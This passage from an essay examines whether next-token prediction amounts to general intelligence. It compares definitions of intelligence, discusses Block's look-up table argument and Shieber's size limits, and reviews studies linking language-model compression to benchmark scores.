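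By this standard, the training run is a kind of adaptation, since the weights adjust to the text with limited resources, but it adapts to only one fixed task. The finished base model can adapt only to its prompt, and it retains nothing it picked up there once the prompt ends. An agent that tries a fix, reads the error message and tries another comes closer to what Wang describes. But unless it keeps notes or someone trains it further, it will be no better prepared for a similar problem the next day.

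François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave learning an even larger role in 2019. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it meets a task, experience is what it gets while learning the task, and generalization difficulty is how far the situations it must then handle differ from those it has seen. Roughly, the measure divides generalization difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a new card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after two million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure. The measure divides by prior knowledge and experience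 because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge.

Chollet's definition is the least favorable to next-token training because it divides by prior knowledge and experience. The trillions of training tokens count as experience when the definition is applied to the training program, and whatever the finished model has kept from them counts as prior knowledge when it faces a new task. Both lower the score. A base model can still do well by learning something unfamiliar from a few examples in its prompt, which is what Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test. Ordinary post-training raises skill, but the extra practice also counts against the system.

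The final log loss doesn't measure this kind of efficiency. The prequential code length comes closer because it measures how fast a network learns the training text, but it doesn't measure how fast the network learns tasks that the text doesn't cover.

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI has arrived, reject learning speed as a criterion. They say a chess master who needed ten years is just as good a player as one who needed one. This is true of chess, but it doesn't answer Chollet, who separates skill from intelligence for this reason. Many people would say the faster learner has more talent. A better argument against Chollet is that an old expert may learn more slowly than a child and still deserve to be called more intelligent. Legg and Hutter discuss the same comparison and largely side with learning. They see solving a hard problem at once as a matter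 of experience, and intelligence as closer to how quickly one can adapt. Their formula reflects this, because an agent that takes longer to work out an environment usually collects less reward in the meantime.

### Sutton's objection that prediction is not a goal

In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton used these ideas to argue against next-token prediction. He started from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Patel suggested that language models have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a goal in the relevant sense because it does not aim to change the world, and the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts. He also objected that a model trained on text learns what a person would say in a situation rather than what would happen if it acted, and that it doesn't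 learn from what happens once it is in use.

In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter writes, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." This is hard to dispute as a description of next-token training, because the next token in a training document is already fixed and the model's output can't change it.

A trained model's outputs can be actions, even though its training never treated them as such. Each token it generates becomes part of its own input and part of what a user or program reads and acts on. A sentence that tells a technician to restart a server can change the world as much as a robot's arm can. But a base model still has no goal that favors one outcome over another. Given text about a broken server, it may continue with a repair or with a complaint about the hosting company.

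Post-training can supply that preference, which was Patel's main reply. A system trained on rewards for correct proofs has a goal. In a later essay, Patel argued that imitation and learning from reward are complementary, because imitation gives a model the knowledge it needs to start earning rewards. The *DeepSeek-R1* method, for example, scores attempts at a question only against each other. The model learns nothing when every attempt fails, so the base model has to succeed sometimes before reward can improve it. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof but considered mathematics a special case, because it involves calculating consequences rather than finding out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

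Eddy Keming Chen's group instead replies that intelligence does not require goals of one's own. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, objects that this asserts the conclusion. On a fairly common view, a generally intelligent system must be able to form and pursue new goals in new situations, and the example gives no reason to reject that view. Conner is right that the argument is thin, but the example is still persuasive, because most people would call something intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never did anything else.

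The oracle gives accurate answers, while a next-token predictor gives only probable ones. Choosing the true answer over the popular one is already a modest goal. The example is therefore evidence against requiring autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals, but it does not show that prediction alone is enough. Even Legg and Hutter allow that something with no goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they leave such cases out because nobody could observe the intelligence and it would make no practical difference.

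### Comparing the definitions

Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo (who was not part of the *Nature* group) compares six definitions in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), including one based purely on prediction. His method comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition of an everyday word is better or worse rather than true or false. It should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Fruitfulness can outweigh closeness to ordinary usage, as when biologists excluded whales from the fish because the narrower category was more useful.

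Chen faults defining intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure because the tests are built around people. "Solving complex problems" is inexact, since what is complex for one system is easy for another. Defining intelligence as adaptation would count bacteria as intelligent, and defining it as learning efficiency would make children more intelligent than adults. Defining it as prediction does best on fruitfulness and simplicity, since predictions are easy to check. But this definition fails on closeness to ordinary usage, because weather forecasting systems would count as intelligent. It also can't distinguish between two people who both foresee rain when only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately *and* to benefit from the prediction. Benefiting involves thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would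 be.

Some of the comparison is unreliable. Chen treats Chollet's definition as assuming unlimited data, but that definition deliberately counts data against a system. Chen also criticizes definitions based on reward for favouring greedy agents, but a measure that adds up all future reward does not favour them, as the playground slide example shows. Chen holds that current AI mostly predicts by reflex, without revising its probabilities as evidence comes in, although small networks trained on coin flips do revise them almost perfectly. Still, the conclusion is interesting because Chen starts from psychology and everyday examples and arrives at the same two parts as AIXI, a predictor and something that uses the predictions.

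*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives machines the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, so it doesn't have to say what intelligence consists of. This definition is the easiest to apply, but it assumes that a high score means the same thing for a machine as for a person, which Legg and Hutter had questioned in 2007. Unlike a person, a machine that does well on an IQ test might be just a collection of separate programs for answering IQ questions. High scores across many tests make this less likely, but they are weaker evidence if the system has trained on similar tests.

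| Definition | What it measures | The training task | A base model | A post-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Conversation that passes for human | Rewards imitation, but cannot take the test | Could take the test, since it imitates people | GPT-4.5 passed when told to play a person |
| Newell and Simon | Symbol manipulation that serves a system's ends | Does not apply | Handles symbols, has no clear ends | Has ends, given by users and training |
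| Legg and Hutter | Reward earned across all computable environments | No score | No score until someone adds actions and rewards | Has a score that nobody can compute |
| Wang | Adaptation with too little knowledge and resources | Adapts weights to one fixed task | Adapts only to its prompt | Adapts during a task, and may forget afterwards |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | Uses vast experience, which counts against it | Gets credit for learning new tasks from few examples | The same, with more training counted against it |
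| Hendrycks and colleagues | Range and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Does not apply | Depends on test results | Depends on test results |
| Sutton, after McCarthy | Achieving goals in the world | Not a goal | Has no goal | Has goals, but learns little from its own experience |
| Joseph Chen | Predicting accurately and benefiting from it | Trains only the first part | Predicts, but does not benefit | Can do both |

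One reason next-token prediction doesn't qualify as intelligence under these definitions is that most of them define intelligence by behavior, and a training task has no behavior. The claim that "next-token prediction is general intelligence" therefore has to be about the systems it trains.

The other reason does count against some of those systems. Most of the definitions require action, goals or quick learning, and a base model that only continues text has no goals, and its only action is producing output. Post-training and tools add the missing goals and actions. Quick learning is harder to add this way, because further training makes a system more skilled without necessarily making it learn faster.

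### Whether "general" means anything

All of this assumes that general intelligence exists, which some researchers deny. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these abilities conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

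In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program plays far better, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Evolution made humans good at a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and definitions of AGI treat that set as "general".

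Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides are partly right, because Hassabis and Musk describe what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder's group describes what it can learn with the resources it has. A large enough language model with an external memory might also be able to compute anything in principle, so defining generality by unlimited resources does little to distinguish people from machines.

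Goldfeder's group rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter had already answered that their formula doesn't weight all environments equally, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A scale can also be useful even if no system can reach the top. The objection is stronger against anyone who sets perfect generality as an engineering goal.

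Instead of AGI, the group proposes aiming for systems that can quickly learn to exceed people at any important task. They expect self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts parts of its data from other parts, to provide the general knowledge for this. Next-token prediction is a kind of self-supervised learning, so these critics do not reject the principle behind it. They want to combine that principle with models of the world that a system can use for planning.

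Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep the term "general intelligence" but deny that it names a single quantity. They understand it as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 and an equally plausible one a very different number. Even people would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

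They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. If they are right, neither failing an easy puzzle nor scoring high on an IQ test settles whether a language model has general intelligence. Legg and Hutter tried to solve this problem by weighting environments by simplicity instead of human priorities. But the choice of programming language still affects the ranking, and an environment's simplicity doesn't indicate whether anyone cares about it. Reporting which goals a system achieves, in which environments and after how much training, seems more informative than giving a single verdict.

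### A correction or a moved standard?

Critics of AI have a reputation for changing the test after a machine passes it. People regarded chess as a high point of human intellect until computers mastered it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." After a machine passed the Turing test, Bergen said that the test now measures humanlikeness, which could look like another case.

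The criteria that exclude pure prediction, goals and learning, are older than today's language models, so nobody invented them to keep those models out. The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence in 1937 as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and others in the early twentieth century called it the capacity to profit by experience or to acquire capacity. Hutter separated active from passive problems in 2000. Chollet's exact measure is more recent, but it also came out before GPT-3, in 2019. The complaint about humanlikeness is older than these models too, since Legg and Hutter cite versions of it from the 1990s.

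Definitions of general intelligence have also become less demanding. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in the same Scientific American article, common definitions of AGI dropped such physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling with them. This left the tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which is where language models are strongest.

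Carnap's approach allows a definition to change if the new one is more useful. Widening "intelligence" to include accurate prediction by itself would bring in weather forecasting systems and erase the difference between foreseeing a problem and dealing with it, and it is hard to see what researchers would gain. Legg and Hutter's definition already covers agents built on language models, because it applies to any system that acts, regardless of its training. Whether such an agent is generally intelligent depends on how well it does across many environments.

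## The view that good answers do not show intelligence

Most of these definitions judge a system by what it does. Many philosophers think this misses something essential, because a system can produce intelligent answers by a method that involves no intelligence. If they are right, a test score cannot show that a language model is intelligent unless we also know how the model produced its answers.

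### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument for this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts from a refined version of Turing's test, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but only searches a list.

1. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour. Imagine a list of them all.
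2. A very large team of programmers keeps only the conversations in which one side's replies are always sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might use the answers that one particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
4. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and carries on like this until the hour is up.

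If the judge asks "Do you like opera?", the machine might reply "Only when the soprano dies early." A programmer thought of that joke, and the machine only matched the question against a list. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it would pass any one-hour test of conversation. He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies because of someone else's intelligence. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, the programmers don't hear the questions, because they finished their work before the conversation began.

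Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. The processing does not have to be like ours. Block would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but had a very different psychology. He rules out one kind of processing and says little about what the acceptable kinds have in common, except that they have a certain "richness", which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

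Block uses a chess example to answer the complaint that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent". Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but only by playing each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops treating the games as evidence of Jones's skill, while still using "intelligent" in its ordinary sense.

The argument works against defining intelligence as giving good answers. Whether it counts against language models depends on how much they resemble the table. Nobody writes a model's replies in advance, and Block accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning could have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. But people did write the training text, and the chess story suggests that a performance is misleading evidence of intelligence to the extent that it copies someone else's.

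In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose a null hypothesis, to be accepted until evidence refutes it, that a language model is a "Blockhead", the usual name for Block's machine. The hypothesis has some support, because models can reproduce long passages of their training text word for word. A model that had seen an exam's questions and answers in training would be like a student who found the answer key online. They ultimately reject the hypothesis, arguing that models can also combine patterns from their training text flexibly enough to produce new work.

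### The Chinese room and the octopus

Two other thought experiments are often discussed alongside Block's, but their conclusions are different. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding either. Searle argues that a computer also handles symbols only by their form, so running a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese.

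Unlike Block's argument, which rules out one trivial program, Searle's rules out every program, so no discovery about what a language model has learned could change his conclusion. His conclusion would be the same however the model was trained, so it has little bearing on what next-token prediction in particular achieves.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen anything on land, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk easily. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some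 sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Unlike Block and Searle, Bender and Koller describe a system whose answers eventually go wrong, so evidence can count for or against their argument. Their octopus has read much less than a language model, which has seen a great deal of advice about bears. A language model is therefore less likely to fail as the octopus does, but this does not answer the claim about meaning, since someone could pass on good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is.

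### The exchange in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026) argues from behaviour that current language models have general intelligence. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, the group says that people infer each other's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads. The group thinks the same should apply to machines. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation, then expert work such as solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and finally revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The group held that the best models had already reached the first two.

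Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. One considers the possible causes of the behaviour and accepts the one that explains it best. An imaginary look-up table does not refute such an inference, because the best explanation of a real conversation can be correct even if another cause is conceivable.

In the discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin uses the table against the comment's opening definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. He thinks the definition fails because a big enough table could do any of these tasks that involve only a keyboard. His better argument is that the inference from good answers to intelligence has to take all the available information into account. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had been working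 hard to make things that merely look like fruit. When a person talks sensibly, we also know that they have a human brain and, usually, that nobody is giving them the answers. With a language model, we know that engineers trained it on human writing to produce more text like it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a similar objection, calling it circular to build a system and evaluate it with the same tests. These objections are good reasons to discount fluent conversation as evidence of intelligence, since imitating human text should produce it. They are weaker against evidence from solving problems, because a program that runs correctly is a real program however it was produced. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

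Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the longer version, they argue that Chen's group mistakes an increasingly good statistical approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. They point out that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment by Herrnstein and Loveland, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not think this shows that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

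They also cite a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, that asked people and language models to judge how reliable news sources were. The two often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge what sounds plausible instead of weighing evidence.

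This difference is interesting, but the researchers found it by studying behaviour. It shows that comparing only final answers is too crude, and supports looking at more of what a system does, including how its confidence changes with the evidence. Several of their other complaints, such as that models struggle with long tasks and become unreliable in unfamiliar situations, are also about performance, so a better model could overcome them. They also played down AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques, but that complaint is already out of date because AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

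The phrase "statistical approximation" also describes the mechanism less precisely than it seems to. It could refer to a table of word frequencies or to a network that identifies its task and adapts its predictions. Block's objection has force because he specifies exactly how his machine works, whereas the reply to Chen's group does not do this for language models.

### How big the table would have to be

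The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. By his rough estimate, it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that this does not matter, because a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible, even if nobody could build it.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is right about the definition. But he argues that a real conversation can provide overwhelming evidence that a machine is not using a table. Each additional bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table of them soon becomes too large to store.

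- Quantum theory suggests that nothing can store a bit in a space less than about 10^−35 metres across. Filling the observable universe with bits of that size would give about 10^184 of them, which Shieber rounds up to 10^200.
- Because 10^200 is about 2^670, a table that size runs out of room when conversations contain about 670 bits.
- English carries about 1 bit per character, so this is about 670 characters, or 140 words. At normal speaking speed, that takes less than a minute.

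With a stricter physical limit of about 10^120 bits, the conversation needs only about 80 words. Even if Shieber's estimate of the universe's capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude too low, 800 words would be enough. Shieber says the stricter limit holds however finely matter divides, in reply to Block's suggestion that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that a table could fit inside a space the size of a head.

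Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds that a table is useless if signals from its far end take too long to reach the machine. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, no table could sustain more than about 27 seconds of conversation. A table with a radius of a mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would sustain 5.6 seconds.

One good conversation proves little, because a small table might happen to contain the right replies. The judge has to be free to choose the questions, so that the conversation is a sample of all possible conversations. Shieber calculates that if a machine can handle less than half of these, the probability that it will do well in more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is less than about 1 in 500. The probability that it will do well in more than 750 of 1,000 is less than about 1 in 10^27.

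The same reasoning applies to language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different strings of 100 tokens. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up about 10^13 bits. It cannot store a separate answer to each string, because it has less than one bit for every 10^450 strings.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so this comparison exaggerates the problem. A fairer count uses Shannon's estimates of the entropy of English. At 1 bit per character and four characters per token, 100 tokens contain about 400 bits, so there are roughly 2^400, or 10^120, plausible strings. At his lowest estimate, 0.6 bits per character, there are still about 10^72, far more than any model could store.

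The amount a model can memorize is also smaller than its size on disk. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If this also holds for the largest K2-Horizon model, its 379 billion weights can store about 1.4 trillion bits. That is less than a tenth of a bit for each of its 15.1 trillion training tokens, so the model could have memorized only a small part of its training text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more and more real text, the models memorized until they reached their capacity and then began to generalize.

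A model that replies sensibly to most of what people could ask must therefore be generalizing, meaning that it uses the same procedures for many different questions. This rules out Block's table as an account of such a model, but not a mixture of stored answers and shortcuts, particularly if a test contains mostly common questions. Block suggested a hybrid machine with relatively few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" for everything else. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, a 2014 paper in *Minds and Machines*, argues that this should not count as a look-up table, which has to be exhaustive. That seems right, because whether the hybrid is intelligent depends on its tricks, and tricks that worked on every subject would be hard to dismiss as unintelligent.

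Generalizing still falls far short of understanding. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, could respond to any sentence containing the word "father" by asking what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. This one rule covered an unlimited number of sentences, though ELIZA understood none of them. Shieber is careful to claim only that he has defeated Block's argument, which leaves open whether another argument against the Turing test succeeds.

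*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses generalization to distinguish knowing from memorizing. Choi points out that the rulebook in Searle's room must cover arithmetic, since someone could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. No finite book can list all the answers, so the book must contain a procedure for multiplying. Choi then defines a system's intelligence density as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its description. A multiplication table has 100 entries for numbers up to 10 and 10,000 for numbers up to 100, so its description grows with the number of answers. Instructions for long multiplication stay the same length however large the numbers are. Choi calls the first case memorizing and the second knowing.

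The distinction is useful, and it agrees with the compression view that a short description of many correct answers captures a pattern. But by this definition a few lines of code know multiplication, while an electronic circuit that adds two numbers correctly does not know addition, because bigger numbers need a bigger circuit. Choi's "knowing" is therefore a name for one kind of generalization. Choi argues that it answers Searle wherever one can specify what counts as a correct answer. Searle would probably not be persuaded, because he already assumed that all the room's answers were good.

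### What "just a next-token predictor" leaves open

The phrase "just a next-token predictor" only names a task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that this leaves open which algorithm carries it out. The person who guessed letters for Shannon in 1951 did much the same task with a human brain, and a table of word frequencies can attempt it too. People who use the phrase usually mean it as a claim about how the model works, though, and Block's argument shows why such a claim would matter.

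In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared next-token training with evolution to distinguish how an ability arises from how it works. He was answering readers who said that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. In his account, a child learns to add partly because adding helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but later does sums by following the steps of arithmetic.

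Alexander supports this with research by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. In fixed-width text, the end of a line depends on how many characters the line already contains. The researchers found that Claude represents this count as a position along a spiral curve in six-dimensional space. A separate internal feature for each possible count would take about a hundred features, and a single feature that grew with the count would not be precise enough. Claude has a similar curve for the expected length of the line, and it compares the two by, in effect, rotating one against the other.

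A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction, but the model's method would be hard to guess from the name of the task. The finding shows that the model is not simply looking up how often line breaks follow a given word. It is not evidence of thought, though, because a mechanical typewriter also keeps track of its position on the line and rings a bell near the end.

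Language models are trained by statistically optimizing token prediction, but knowing this does not explain why a model answers one question correctly and another wrongly. If it did explain what models do, as Vannacci claims, Vannacci would have an answer to both Alexander and Chen's group. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci would also require evidence that a machine's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. No machine could meet that condition, because a complete account of its mechanism would explain everything it does, just as a complete neuroscience would explain everything people do.

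A better answer to Alexander is that training favours some algorithms over others, even though the task does not determine which one a model learns. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people would write, whether or not it is true. It should therefore favour methods that produce plausible text even when the evidence is poor, and the models' overconfident verdicts on news sources are consistent with this. Alexander accepts that brains and models have different strengths and weaknesses because they learned to predict different things. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text can therefore help to anticipate its mistakes, even though it does not show that the model cannot think. This knowledge is less helpful for models that have also had reward-based training, because rewarding correct answers favours accuracy over mere plausibility.

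## Whether better prediction brings broader ability and understanding

If predicting text well produces general ability, a model trained on text should also predict other kinds of data well. And if good prediction requires understanding, a good predictor should contain something like the rule that produced its data. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on base models and on small networks trained for the purpose.

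### Compressing pictures and speech with a text model

Delétang and colleagues took one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech, and cut them into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each piece of a photograph was a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels, with one byte per pixel. They then compressed each piece separately with arithmetic coding, using predictions from language models whose weights were fixed. For comparison, they ran two general-purpose compressors, gzip and LZMA2, as well as the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC.

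The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the models' weights. The standard programs ran on both whole files and the small pieces, and the table shows the better result.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 68.6 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
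| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla (43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech) than its table of results does. By either set, a model trained on websites, books and code compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC.

Chinchilla probably compresses images and recordings by adapting to each piece as it reads it, since compression improved as it read more of the piece. Its training text may have included a few images or recordings encoded as characters, but Delétang's group thinks this unlikely. The model's compression of them is therefore good evidence that some of what a large model learns from text applies to other kinds of patterns.

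Chinchilla's image compression is weaker evidence that it understands pictures. The group also gave Chinchilla the left half of every row of a photograph and had it generate the right half. The result was much less noisy than gzip's but still incoherent. A compressor can save many bits just because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, without any information about what the picture shows.

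The small transformers in the study had trained only on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. They compressed Wikipedia well but roughly doubled the size of the photographs, which took about as many bits as random bytes did. (Confident but wrong predictions can make a compressed file larger than the original.) So training on text doesn't by itself produce a general predictor. These networks differed from Chinchilla in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

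In a follow-up, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to about 20 million weights on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or a mixture. The networks beat standard compression programs on the kinds of data they had trained on, even when the compressed size included the network's weights. The best network compressed sound to 49% of its original size, for example, compared with 54% for FLAC. But a network trained only on text still could not beat the standard programs on images or sound. Small networks had not become general even with over a thousand times more text, which suggests that size matters, though Chinchilla was also trained on more text, and more varied text. Networks trained on all three kinds of data did almost as well on each as networks trained on that kind alone. So the small networks' breadth came from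 the range of their training data and hardly at all from skill at predicting one kind.

Counting the weights as part of the compressed size reverses the result for large models. Llama 2's 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, so it turns one gigabyte of text into about 14. Without the weights, it saves 0.14 gigabytes per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 100 gigabytes to make up for their size. Llama 2 is therefore an inefficient way to store one gigabyte of any data. This counts less against its generality, because the same weights compressed text, photographs and speech without adjustment.

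### Whether better compressors score higher on tests

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how well 31 publicly available models compress text with how well they do on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they collected about 100 million characters of matching text (web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, respectively). They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They measured compression in bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently, so loss per token would not be comparable.

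In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that all the models fall on a downward-sloping straight line. Across all three areas combined, it was −0.93, and a model's average score typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points. The pattern held across models from different companies and with different designs.

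Huang's group tested only base models. A post-trained model has learned to predict answers to requests and no longer predicts arbitrary text well, so its bits per character would understate its abilities. The group also relied on a common belief that models acquire their intelligence before post-training and that it changes little afterwards. That belief was easier to hold in 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 improved greatly at mathematics through training that rewarded correct answers. Excluding post-trained models was reasonable for measuring compression, but those were the models most likely to depart from the line.

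A correlation across models does not show that compression causes ability. The models differ in size, in how much text they trained on and in how carefully their developers selected it, and any of these could improve both compression and ability. For example, a company that adds Python to its training text gets a model that is better at both predicting and writing Python. A defender of the compression view can rightly reply that these improvements all act through better prediction, because training a base model works by lowering its log loss. But two models with the same average loss can have learned different things, and so have different abilities.

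A better test would change either compression or benchmark scores while holding the other steady. Huang and colleagues mention a case close to this, in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training text raised a model's scores on multiple-choice tests by more than 10 points but left its score on open questions unchanged. In their own data, the DeepSeek-Coder models scored consistently above the line, perhaps because their training included private material similar to the tests. The group excluded three Qwen models from the mathematics results because their training data appeared to include the test questions. These examples show that benchmark scores can rise without better compression, though some of those gains reflect preparation for the test more than ability. The similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's perplexity record are a more serious problem for the causal claim.

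The correlation also depends on which text the models compress. It became much weaker when Huang's group compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. A low loss on one kind of text therefore mostly indicates ability in related tasks. If compression measured one general capacity, the choice of text should have mattered less.

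### A curve instead of a line

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with several newer models and at first found no clear correlation, partly because base models often fail tests for trivial reasons. StarCoder2-3B, for example, gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark. The researchers therefore briefly trained every model on 4,995 extra examples, meant to teach the expected format without adding knowledge, and StarCoder2-3B then gave only one empty answer. They also broadened the test to include repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs, in several programming languages.

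After these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, so each equal drop in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. If one drop raises a score from 20% to 25%, the next raises it to about 31%, and the one after that to 39%. The group explains the earlier result by noting that such a curve looks straight over a narrow range. The curve cannot continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%.

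The group reports a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. If the first error is measured in logarithms and the second in scores, the comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the units differ. The choice between a line and a curve also matters less than the finding that bits per character predicted a broad average of coding skills noticeably better than it predicted any one of them. It predicted performance in the database language SQL poorly, probably because the models had trained mostly on Python.

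### What a network keeps and what it discards

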